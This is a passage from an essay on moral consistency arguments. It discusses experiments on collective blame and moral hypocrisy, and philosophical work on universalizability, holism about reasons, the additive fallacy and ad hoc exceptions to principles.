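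Between the first two rounds, Muslim extremists carried out a large attack in Spain itself. People who had done the exercise blamed Muslims less for it than the control group did. This is perhaps the best evidence that the exercise changed what people thought, because they did it before the attack and so had not rehearsed an answer about that attack.

The exercise had a stronger effect on people who value consistency in themselves and others. This fits the researchers' explanation that people blame Muslims less to avoid contradicting themselves.

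*Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a paper on political hostility, offers another reading of the exercise. People can lack the standing to blame someone, for example because they have done something similar, and those who realize this tend to keep their criticism to themselves. On this reading, participants may have gone on blaming Muslims privately but felt less entitled to say so. The result after the attack in Spain doesn't rule this out, because participants could have remembered for a month that they had no right to judge.

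Bruneau and Kteily worked on all of these experiments. They replicated the Spanish result with Urbiola in a second study, but no independent team appears to have published a replication.

### Blaming one's own group more

Someone who gives Muslims a blame rating of 35 and white Americans a rating of 10 could also become consistent by raising the rating for white Americans to 35, a kind of levelling down. We can't tell from the American experiments whether anyone did this, because the researchers asked about white Americans only during the exercise, so the control group gave no ratings of them for comparison.

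The averages limit how common it could have been. The 99 people who did the exercise in the first study gave white Americans an average of 9.7. At most 19 of them could have answered 50 or more, because 20 such answers would have raised the average above 10 even if everyone else had answered 0.

The order of the questions also made levelling down unlikely. Participants rated how much white Americans were to blame before they rated Muslims in general, so they had no earlier answer about Muslims to match. A harder test would ask about Muslims first. Some people might then blame white Americans more to avoid admitting a double standard. Bruneau and colleagues suspect that this order would make people feel trapped and weaken the exercise, and they recommend testing it.

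They also cite earlier experiments in which people who supported environmental policies had to recall times when they had wasted water. In one experiment people then used less water, while in another they decided that water rationing mattered less. Both responses reduce the inconsistency, but a campaigner would want only the first.

The exercise did not ask every participant about their own group. About a fifth of the people in the first study were not white, and about half of those in the second were not Christian. A Black participant who says that white Americans are not responsible for Roof is not excusing his own group. His answer still conflicts with blaming all Muslims for the Paris attacks, but self-interest is a less likely explanation for his answer.

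### Do people excuse any group they belong to?

The exercise exposes a double standard, so it can work only on people who have one. A 2007 experiment by Valdesolo and DeSteno suggested that almost everyone does. Its 76 participants were more forgiving of selfish behaviour by a member of their own group, even though the groups were meaningless.

In *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”*, Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024) repeated the experiment online with 610 Americans. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, participants estimated how many dots were on a screen, and the researchers then labelled them "overestimators" or "underestimators" at random. Later, one person could choose who got an easy eight-minute picture puzzle and who got twenty minutes of hard logic problems, and participants judged how fair the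 choice was.

After excluding people who took the hard task themselves, the researchers found that the rest generally judged members of the other group to be as fair as members of their own. Only those who identified strongly with their new group favoured it. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the 2007 study and records it as a failure.

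The researchers ran a similar experiment with 606 Democrats and Republicans, who did judge members of the other party to be less fair, although the task had nothing to do with politics. Robertson and colleagues think that people in political conflicts mainly disparage the other side, whereas people in artificial groups mainly favour their own. A critic therefore can't assume that people always excuse their own groups, and has to find out whether a particular audience holds a double standard. The American participants clearly held one, since people who skipped the exercise gave Muslims about 35 and people who did it gave white Americans about 10.

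The failed replication is also a reason to test the blame exercise independently. Bruneau and colleagues had far more than 76 participants and found the same effect several times, so their result is better supported than the 2007 finding was. But a second team might choose different questions, or recruit people less used to taking surveys than the American participants, who all came from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk.

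### Counterexamples and moral principles

People doing the blame exercise don't have to state a principle. In 2015, Horne, Powell and Hummel ran two experiments on people who strongly endorsed the utilitarian principle that we should do whatever produces the most good. They gave these people a dilemma in which nearly everyone thinks following the principle would be wrong. A familiar dilemma of this kind is whether a surgeon may kill a healthy man and use his organs to save five patients. After considering the dilemma, participants endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change lasted for several hours.

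These people became less confident in the principle and kept the verdict, as Ruth hoped Alan would. But several hours is not long, and few people organize their lives around a utilitarian principle. Horne, Rottman and Lawrence (2021), in *Can coherence-based interventions change dogged moral beliefs about meat-eating?*, point out that a method that changes abstract principles may not change the moral beliefs that affect what people routinely do.

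*Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 137 students taking a moral philosophy course at Princeton and 62 students who were not taking it. Both groups gave their views on subjects such as eating meat, abortion and the death penalty at the beginning and end of a semester. The philosophy students changed their views more, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and were more likely to switch sides.

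The philosophy students also said that by the end of the semester they relied more on deliberation and less on intuition. Only the drop in intuition was associated with changes of view. Students who deliberated more became more confident of their judgments and were no more likely to change them. The students had chosen the course and were describing their own thinking, so this is far from proof that weaker intuitions caused the changes. However, Oktar and colleagues found no systematic difference between the two groups at the start.

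In the 2015 experiments, an intuition about a case weakened participants' belief in a principle. By contrast, on the course, which presented arguments on both sides, students who changed their minds tended to be those who had come to trust their intuitions less. Neither result shows which response was correct.

A critic can at least make a conflict easier to see. *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference paper, reports an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They gave different answers to the two cases in 62 per cent of the pairs. When they judged the cases again later, people who saw each pair together on one screen reduced their inconsistency by an average of 38 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for people who saw the cases separately. A third group looked at their own earlier answers and said whether they were consistent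 before seeing the pairs together. They reduced their inconsistency by 48 per cent, but the difference from 38 was not statistically significant.

Some participants removed an inconsistency without acknowledging it, and others acknowledged one but did not change their answers. Overall, participants fully resolved 46 per cent of the inconsistencies and left 30 per cent unchanged. Ruth would probably do better to describe Alan's case and the tenants' case side by side than to tell him that he is contradicting himself, though even then he might not change his mind. The experiment measured only the gap between each pair of answers, so it counted a person as improved whether he corrected a mistaken answer or changed a correct answer to match a mistaken one.

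### Persuasion and validity

People who watched the video attacking Islam blamed Muslims about 10 points more than people who watched nothing. Sarsour's interview reduced blame by roughly the same amount, so how far each video changed people's minds doesn't show which made the better argument.

To judge the reversal itself, we have to write down the claims that conflict:

1. If some members of a group commit murder in its name, everyone in the group is responsible.
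2. Dylann Roof committed murder in the name of white people.
3. White Americans in general are not responsible for what he did.

Like the three claims in Ruth's argument, these can't all be true. A participant who moves a slider from 35 to 10 hasn't said which claim he rejects or whether he noticed the conflict.

Ahmad didn't plan the Brussels bombing, didn't help with it and had no way to stop it, which is a good reason not to blame him. This objection to the principle doesn't depend on comparing him with a white American who never met Roof. The comparison helps people notice the reason in a case where they already accept it.

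Some people who blame Muslims would offer a different principle. Bruneau and colleagues quote a January 2015 tweet in which the media owner Rupert Murdoch wrote that Muslims must bear responsibility until they "recognize and destroy their growing jihadist cancer". He seems to blame Muslims for failing to stop the extremists among them. The questions about Roof don't refute this by themselves, because someone could say that white Americans do enough to oppose white supremacists and Muslims don't do enough to oppose jihadists. A critic would have to ask what an ordinary member of either group could do, and whether Murdoch would hold white Americans responsible until they destroy white supremacism, which they haven't done.

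## When a principle's breadth counts against it

Rupert Murdoch's principle escapes the comparison with Dylann Roof because it blames only groups that fail to stop their extremists. Defenders can often escape a reversal like this by offering a principle that covers fewer cases. But a good principle can be broad. Most people who think the accused should hear the evidence against them probably have criminal trials in mind, yet their principle also covers a school that expels pupils without a hearing. A head teacher who has always expelled pupils this way has a reason to stop, and it would be odd to abandon the principle because it covers schools as well as courts.

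Lerner and Leslie (2013) describe two ways in which philosophers settle such conflicts. Those who take the "generalist route" keep the principle and revise their judgement about the case, and those who take the "particularist route" do the opposite. A critic who uses a reversal wants the defender to revise the principle. The critic is entitled to ask for this when five conditions hold:

1. The defender relies on the principle.
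2. He offers it as sufficient, and not as one reason among several.
3. It covers the second case on its own terms.
4. The verdict on the second case is firmer than the principle.
5. No independently motivated restriction excludes the second case.

Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves himself, made a remark in 1809 that meets all five conditions when used against slaveholders who think superior intellect is enough to entitle one person to own another. Nye quotes his observation that although Isaac Newton understood more than other people, "he was not therefore lord of the person or property of others". The slaveholders' principle implies that Newton was entitled to own his neighbours. Few people are more confident of the principle than they are that Newton had no such right, and it is hard to think of a reason to exempt him. But a slaveholder who counts intellect as only one of several reasons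 can agree with Jefferson about Newton and still defend slavery.

A critic can easily make the mistake of attacking a principle that the defender doesn't rely on. Suppose a librarian turns away a man with a dog, and he complains that she lets in children with muddy boots, who make more mess. She turned him away because her colleague at the desk is allergic to dogs. The man could have found out that mess wasn't her reason by asking whether she would admit a clean dog. If she won't give a reason, he should assume the weakest principle that would justify turning him away, because a stronger one is easier to refute.

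The condition about sufficiency protects people who have several reasons for a choice. Suppose a nurse gives the last bed on a ward to Mrs Okafor and mentions that she has been waiting since morning. A critic says that by this reasoning the bed should have gone to a man with a sprained finger who arrived an hour earlier. The nurse can answer that waiting counts in his favour too, but that Mrs Okafor is much more ill. As with the promise to go to the cinema, a reason can be outweighed and still be a reason. The nurse does have to give her other reasons to justify her choice.

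Sometimes the critic widens the principle without noticing. Suppose an allotment society bans bonfires because the smoke drifts into people's houses. That reason also covers smoky barbecues. A critic who applies it to loud radios, because noise drifts into houses too, has widened the principle, unless the society's principle is really that gardeners mustn't annoy the neighbours. Similarly, a slaveholder who said only that whites may enslave blacks could object that Lincoln widened his principle by replying that anyone with fairer skin could then enslave him.

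The principle can also be more secure than the verdict. A teacher holds that two equally good essays should get the same mark. Her colleague objects that a gifted pupil who wrote his in an hour would then get the same mark as one who worked all weekend. Many people are somewhat uneasy about this, but they are surer that the mark should depend on the essay. Peter Singer, whom Lerner and Leslie quote, asks why we shouldn't suspect our judgements about cases in general, and suggests that many of them may come from discarded religions or from customs that outlived their purpose. This is a good reason to ask where a verdict came from, but it doesn't show that we should always prefer the principle, because people inherit their principles too.

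To illustrate the last condition, suppose a swimming pool doesn't let children under eight swim without an adult, because they can't keep themselves safe. A critic points out that it lets in grown men who can barely swim. The manager replies that adults may take risks with their own lives. She didn't invent this restriction to save the rule, since the same idea explains why adults may climb mountains and ride motorcycles.

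### Bennett on judgements and the company they keep

In the exchanges Bennett describes, the critic keeps finding new cases and the speaker keeps revising his principle. Bennett explains that the critic has to appeal to a principle because two moral judgements about different acts can't contradict each other by themselves. Somebody who says that Sam was wrong to lie to a customer and that Kate was right to lie to a burglar has said nothing inconsistent, however similar the two lies were. The judgements conflict only if his other beliefs about which features matter rule out treating the lies differently.

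Bennett asks only that the speaker can produce a principle when challenged, and can honestly say that he now makes the judgement because he accepts that principle. He needn't have reached the judgement by reasoning from it. So a defender relies on a principle, even one he thought of a minute ago, if giving it up would force him to give up his judgement or find another reason for it.

Bennett thinks that someone who makes a judgement must also accept some combination of other judgements, but can choose from many. Bennett expects the critic to do best against judgements that fit badly with the speaker's general outlook, such as a humanist's approval of a hanging or a democrat's condemnation of people who overthrow a tyrant.

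This method leaves the speaker to decide, as honestly as he can, which features matter. In *Moral Arguments*, Foot (1958) attacks the idea that a speaker "alone says which facts are relevant to ethical conclusions". Her example is rudeness. If someone admits that a remark caused offence by showing a lack of respect, he can't deny that it was rude merely because he has his own standards of relevance. If wrongness works in the same way, a slaveholder who sincerely thinks skin colour matters is mistaken, and the critic can say so without waiting for him to feel embarrassed. But "wrong" covers far more than "rude", and it is less clear that its meaning settles what counts as evidence that something is wrong.

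### "What if everyone did that?"

People often object to an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it. This test differs from universalizability, though it sounds like a test of a principle's breadth. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* describes Molly, who prefers one candidate for president but finds getting to the polls inconvenient and knows that her vote is very unlikely to decide the election. She can consistently say that anyone in her position may stay at home, but her candidate could lose if enough of his supporters stayed at home.

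The philosopher Marcus Singer, who is not Peter Singer, argued in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961) that this second kind of reasoning is central to morality. Kerber, in *Verallgemeinerung in der Ethik*, a 1978 review of the German translation, sets out the steps:

1. If the consequences of one person's doing something would be undesirable, that person ought not to do it.
2. So if the consequences of everyone's doing it would be undesirable, not everyone ought to do it.
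3. If not everyone ought to do it, nobody ought to do it without a special reason.

The last step doesn't follow by logic alone, because "not everyone" is usually compatible with "some". Marcus Singer justifies the step by appealing to universalizability. If some people ought not to stay at home on election day, Molly needs a reason why she may.

Without limits, the argument "what if everyone did that?" would forbid harmless acts. Suppose someone says that nobody should produce food, because if everyone did nothing else there would be no doctors or builders. If nobody produced food, everyone would starve, so the same reasoning would also prove that everyone should produce it. Marcus Singer calls an argument invertible when the consequences would be undesirable both if everyone did the act and if nobody did, and he rejects such arguments.

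Another example is eating at six o'clock. If everyone ate at six, nobody would be driving the ambulances or watching the power stations. But the same is true of every other time, so the argument would forbid eating altogether. Marcus Singer calls an argument reiterable when someone can repeat it for any arbitrarily chosen time, place or other detail, and he rules out these arguments too. Kerber mentions a similar example about a restaurant. Not everyone can eat there at a certain hour, but this doesn't mean that nobody may.

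In these examples, the critic's description of the act causes the problem. Hardly anyone thinks that people may produce food no matter how many others already do. A farmer's actual principle might be that people may choose a useful job when others are doing the remaining ones, and the world would be no worse if everyone followed that. Corvino's reply to Rauch, that women would have no husbands if every man married another man, can be answered the same way. A defender of same-sex marriage may hold that people should be free to marry someone they love, and if everyone acted on that, most men would still marry women.

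Kerber makes the more general criticism that the argument only distributes a duty we already recognize. We have to know that a drowning man must be saved before we can ask who should jump in, and not everyone has to. We can't learn which consequences are bad enough to forbid an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it. A reversal has the same limitation, because the critic always has to supply the verdict on the second case.

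### Reasons that change direction

The nurse thought that waiting counted in favour of the man with the sprained finger, but that Mrs Okafor's illness counted for more. The British philosopher W. D. Ross understood duties in much this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, he thought that a prima facie duty, such as the duty to keep a promise, can give way to a more important one. He accepted general principles about which features count for or against an act, but didn't think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what people ought to do overall.

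Jonathan Dancy rejects even those. *Moral Generalism* (Väyrynen 2006) explains Dancy's view, called holism about reasons. A feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to her, but it is no reason at all if she stole the book from a library.

Suppose Marta says that the street should hold a party because the neighbours would enjoy it. A critic replies that the neighbours would also enjoy mocking the boy at number nine. If enjoyment always counts in favour of an act, Marta has to admit that the neighbours' enjoyment is a reason to mock him, even though his misery outweighs it. If Dancy is right that enjoyment doesn't always count in favour, she can deny this. Pleasure in someone's humiliation may even make the mockery worse. The critic's inference then fails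 because it assumes that enjoyment counts the same way in both cases.

Dancy's opponents answer that Marta described her reason too briefly. They would say that innocent enjoyment always counts in favour, and that the neighbours' enjoyment of the mockery isn't innocent. Holists object that this confuses a reason with the conditions that allow it to be one. Väyrynen illustrates the distinction with plants, which water, light and nutrition make grow only if there is no frost. Nobody would list the absence of frost among the things that make them grow.

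Marta can answer her critic without settling this dispute, because she can say what is different about mocking the boy whether innocence is part of her reason or a condition on it. A defender who says only that reasons sometimes change direction hasn't given an answer. A slaveholder could likewise say that the harm he does to his slaves, which would normally count against him, counts for nothing because of their race. Nye would ask him how a difference in skin colour and ancestry could have this effect, and thinks Dancy can probably allow the question as long as it concerns the particular case.

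Nye also argues that if morality contained no regularities, we could learn nothing about one case from a judgement about another. This is a serious objection to the most extreme form of holism, but holists can instead say that a feature which matters in one case will probably matter in a similar one, so a parallel case is evidence but not proof. Some features may always count the same way. Väyrynen notes that holism is compatible with cruelty's counting against an act in every possible case. In Cullity and Holton (2002), *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Cullity defends a middle position on which only some considerations can count for an act in one case and against it in another. If he is right, critics can rely more on comparisons between cases of cruelty than on comparisons between cases of pleasure.

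### Kagan's additive fallacy

A feature can also matter more in one case than in another without switching between counting for an act and counting against it. In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) criticizes philosophers for assuming that each feature adds a separate amount to the case for or against an act.

Compensation is a simple case where this assumption is false. Suppose Lena owes the cost of the damage from an accident multiplied by her share of the responsibility. When she knocks over a £200 vase and it breaks, she owes £200 if the accident was entirely her fault and nothing if a stranger pushed her. If the vase survives, she owes nothing in either case. Somebody who studied only accidents in which the vase survived would conclude that fault makes no difference to what people owe.

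*The Significance of Value Additivity* connects Kagan's criticism with a common style of reasoning he calls a contrast argument. A philosopher describes two cases that differ in only one feature. If the cases seem equally wrong, the philosopher concludes that the feature doesn't matter in itself. In James Rachels's famous example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the child slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Smith and Jones seem equally wicked, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

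This conclusion doesn't follow if features can interact. Perhaps killing is usually worse than letting die, but the difference disappears when both men want a child dead for money. It might still matter for a doctor trying to do the best for her patient. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives everyday examples of wholes that are worth more or less than the sum of their parts, such as a team of mediocre footballers who beat more talented players because they work well together. A manager has to watch one of them play with the others to find out how good he is for the team.

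Kagan's point weakens some parallel cases more than others. If a defender says that a feature is sufficient by itself, one firm counterexample refutes him however features combine, so Kagan's point doesn't affect Jefferson's remark about Newton. The critic is more vulnerable when she uses one case to show that a feature is irrelevant everywhere or has the same weight everywhere. But the defender can't defeat these arguments just by saying that features might interact. He should be able to say which ones do and why, as we can with Lena's vase, where she has no cost to pay a share of if nothing is broken.

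### Principles that allow exceptions

If a principle can have exceptions and still be true, a defender might simply call the critic's second case an exception. Two accounts of such principles show what he would have to accept if he did.

Väyrynen is willing to grant Dancy that reasons vary from case to case, but denies that morality can therefore do without principles. He thinks principles are hedged, which means, roughly, that a feature is a reason for or against an act as long as whatever makes it a reason is present. For example, a promise may give someone a reason to keep it because he has freely invited another person to rely on him. This also explains why someone whom a fraudster tricked into promising may have no reason to keep his promise, since he didn't freely invite anyone to rely on him.

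The critic can then check whether the second case has whatever made the feature important in the first. If it does, the defender can't call the case an exception, but if it doesn't, the principle never covered that case. If the defender doesn't know exactly what makes promises binding, he and the critic will have to work that out before they can agree on which cases are parallel.

*Moral Principles as Generics* (2023) compares moral principles with sentences such as "Tigers are striped", which linguists call generics. A generic can be true despite counterexamples, and it doesn't specify how many things fit it. People accept that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only about 1 per cent are infected, but not that books are paperbacks, although most are. "Lying is wrong" seems to work similarly. It remains true when somebody lies to save an innocent person's life, and adding "usually" changes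 its meaning only slightly.

On this account, some principles have no exceptions. "Bishops move diagonally" is a generic too, but a chess player can't defend an illegal bishop move by saying that the rule holds only in general. *Moral Principles as Generics* suggests that the rule against torturing babies may also have no exceptions.

A defender who retreats to a generic can no longer rely on it alone to settle his own case. Suppose a landlady turns down a student because students are noisy, and the student points out that the landlady's own daughter is a quiet student. The landlady can truthfully reply that she was speaking generally. But then her generalization doesn't establish that this applicant is noisy, just as the one about ticks doesn't establish that a particular tick is infected. *Moral Principles as Generics* urges caution about all reasoning from a general moral claim to a verdict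 on a particular act. The landlady may have evidence that most students are noisy, and could use it as the bus company might have used sex as a proxy for strength. She would then have to defend using a proxy and explain why she can't just ask for a reference.

### Reasoned and ad hoc restrictions

The defender of a principle can nearly always remove a counterexample by adding an exception. The fact that an exception appears only after the objection proves little, though it tends to make critics suspicious. As Bennett pointed out, people often discover what they think by considering cases they hadn't thought of. A more useful test is what else the exception explains.

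Suppose somebody says that people may not cut one another with knives, and then remembers surgeons. He adds that cutting is permissible when the patient agrees and the operation is for her benefit. This exception also explains why dentists may drill teeth and why a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses. Those two cases support the exception because he didn't add it to account for them.

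A lecturer who takes marks off late essays may have a harder time defending her exceptions. She excuses a student who was in hospital because he couldn't work, and would excuse one whose house had flooded for the same reason. She also excuses members of the rowing team, which she coaches, because they train at dawn. Other students get up at dawn to clean offices. If she won't excuse them too, early mornings can't be her reason. Kerber reports Marcus Singer's view that an exception must itself hold for every similar case, and that "I am I" is no ground for one. An exception is another principle, so a critic can test its breadth in the same way. Judges who ask for a limiting principle are asking for an exception that would pass this test.

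A further test is whether someone would accept the restriction without knowing whom it favoured. The lecturer could ask whether she would excuse early training if she didn't know which students were on her team. John Rawls used the same idea on a larger scale when he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. A restriction that suits its author can still pass this test. Surgeons benefit from the exception for surgery, but so do patients, so someone who didn't know whether she would be a surgeon or a patient has good reason to accept it.

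We need the test from ignorance because a bad restriction can explain a great deal. The belief that whites rank above blacks explained slavery as well as the laws on who could vote, testify and marry whom. A slaveholder could truthfully say that his restriction fitted all the other laws he approved of. He would be much less likely to accept it if he didn't know what colour he would be.

We still have to decide what the person doesn't know. A rule that humans may eat pigs looks fair to someone who knows he is human but not which human he is, and much less fair to someone who might turn out to be a pig. Those who think species matters in itself will say the person should know he is human, and their critics will say that this assumes the answer. The test works best where both sides already agree that everyone affected counts equally, as the lecturer's students do.

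A restriction can also pass the test from ignorance yet explain nothing. The philosopher Brad Hooker holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the best set of rules, roughly the set that would do the most good if the overwhelming majority of people accepted it. He takes an overwhelming majority to mean 90 per cent. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* explains why he doesn't say 100. If everyone accepted the rules, nobody would need deterring, so the best set would contain no rules for punishing offenders. This is a good reason to choose a figure below 100, but it doesn't favour 90 over 85.

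The objection to Hooker's figure of 90 per cent is that it serves only to avoid a bad result. Michael Ridge, who said it seemed "pulled out of thin air", proposed averaging a code's value over every possible level of acceptance. Holly Smith then asked why every level should count when only one will in fact occur. Hooker himself admitted that he was worried about what counts as an overwhelming majority. An arbitrary voting age is easier to defend, because an election needs some age limit and voters can change it later. Hooker's figure is part of an account of what makes acts wrong, so if changing it from 90 to 85 would make some acts permissible, he needs a reason for the difference.
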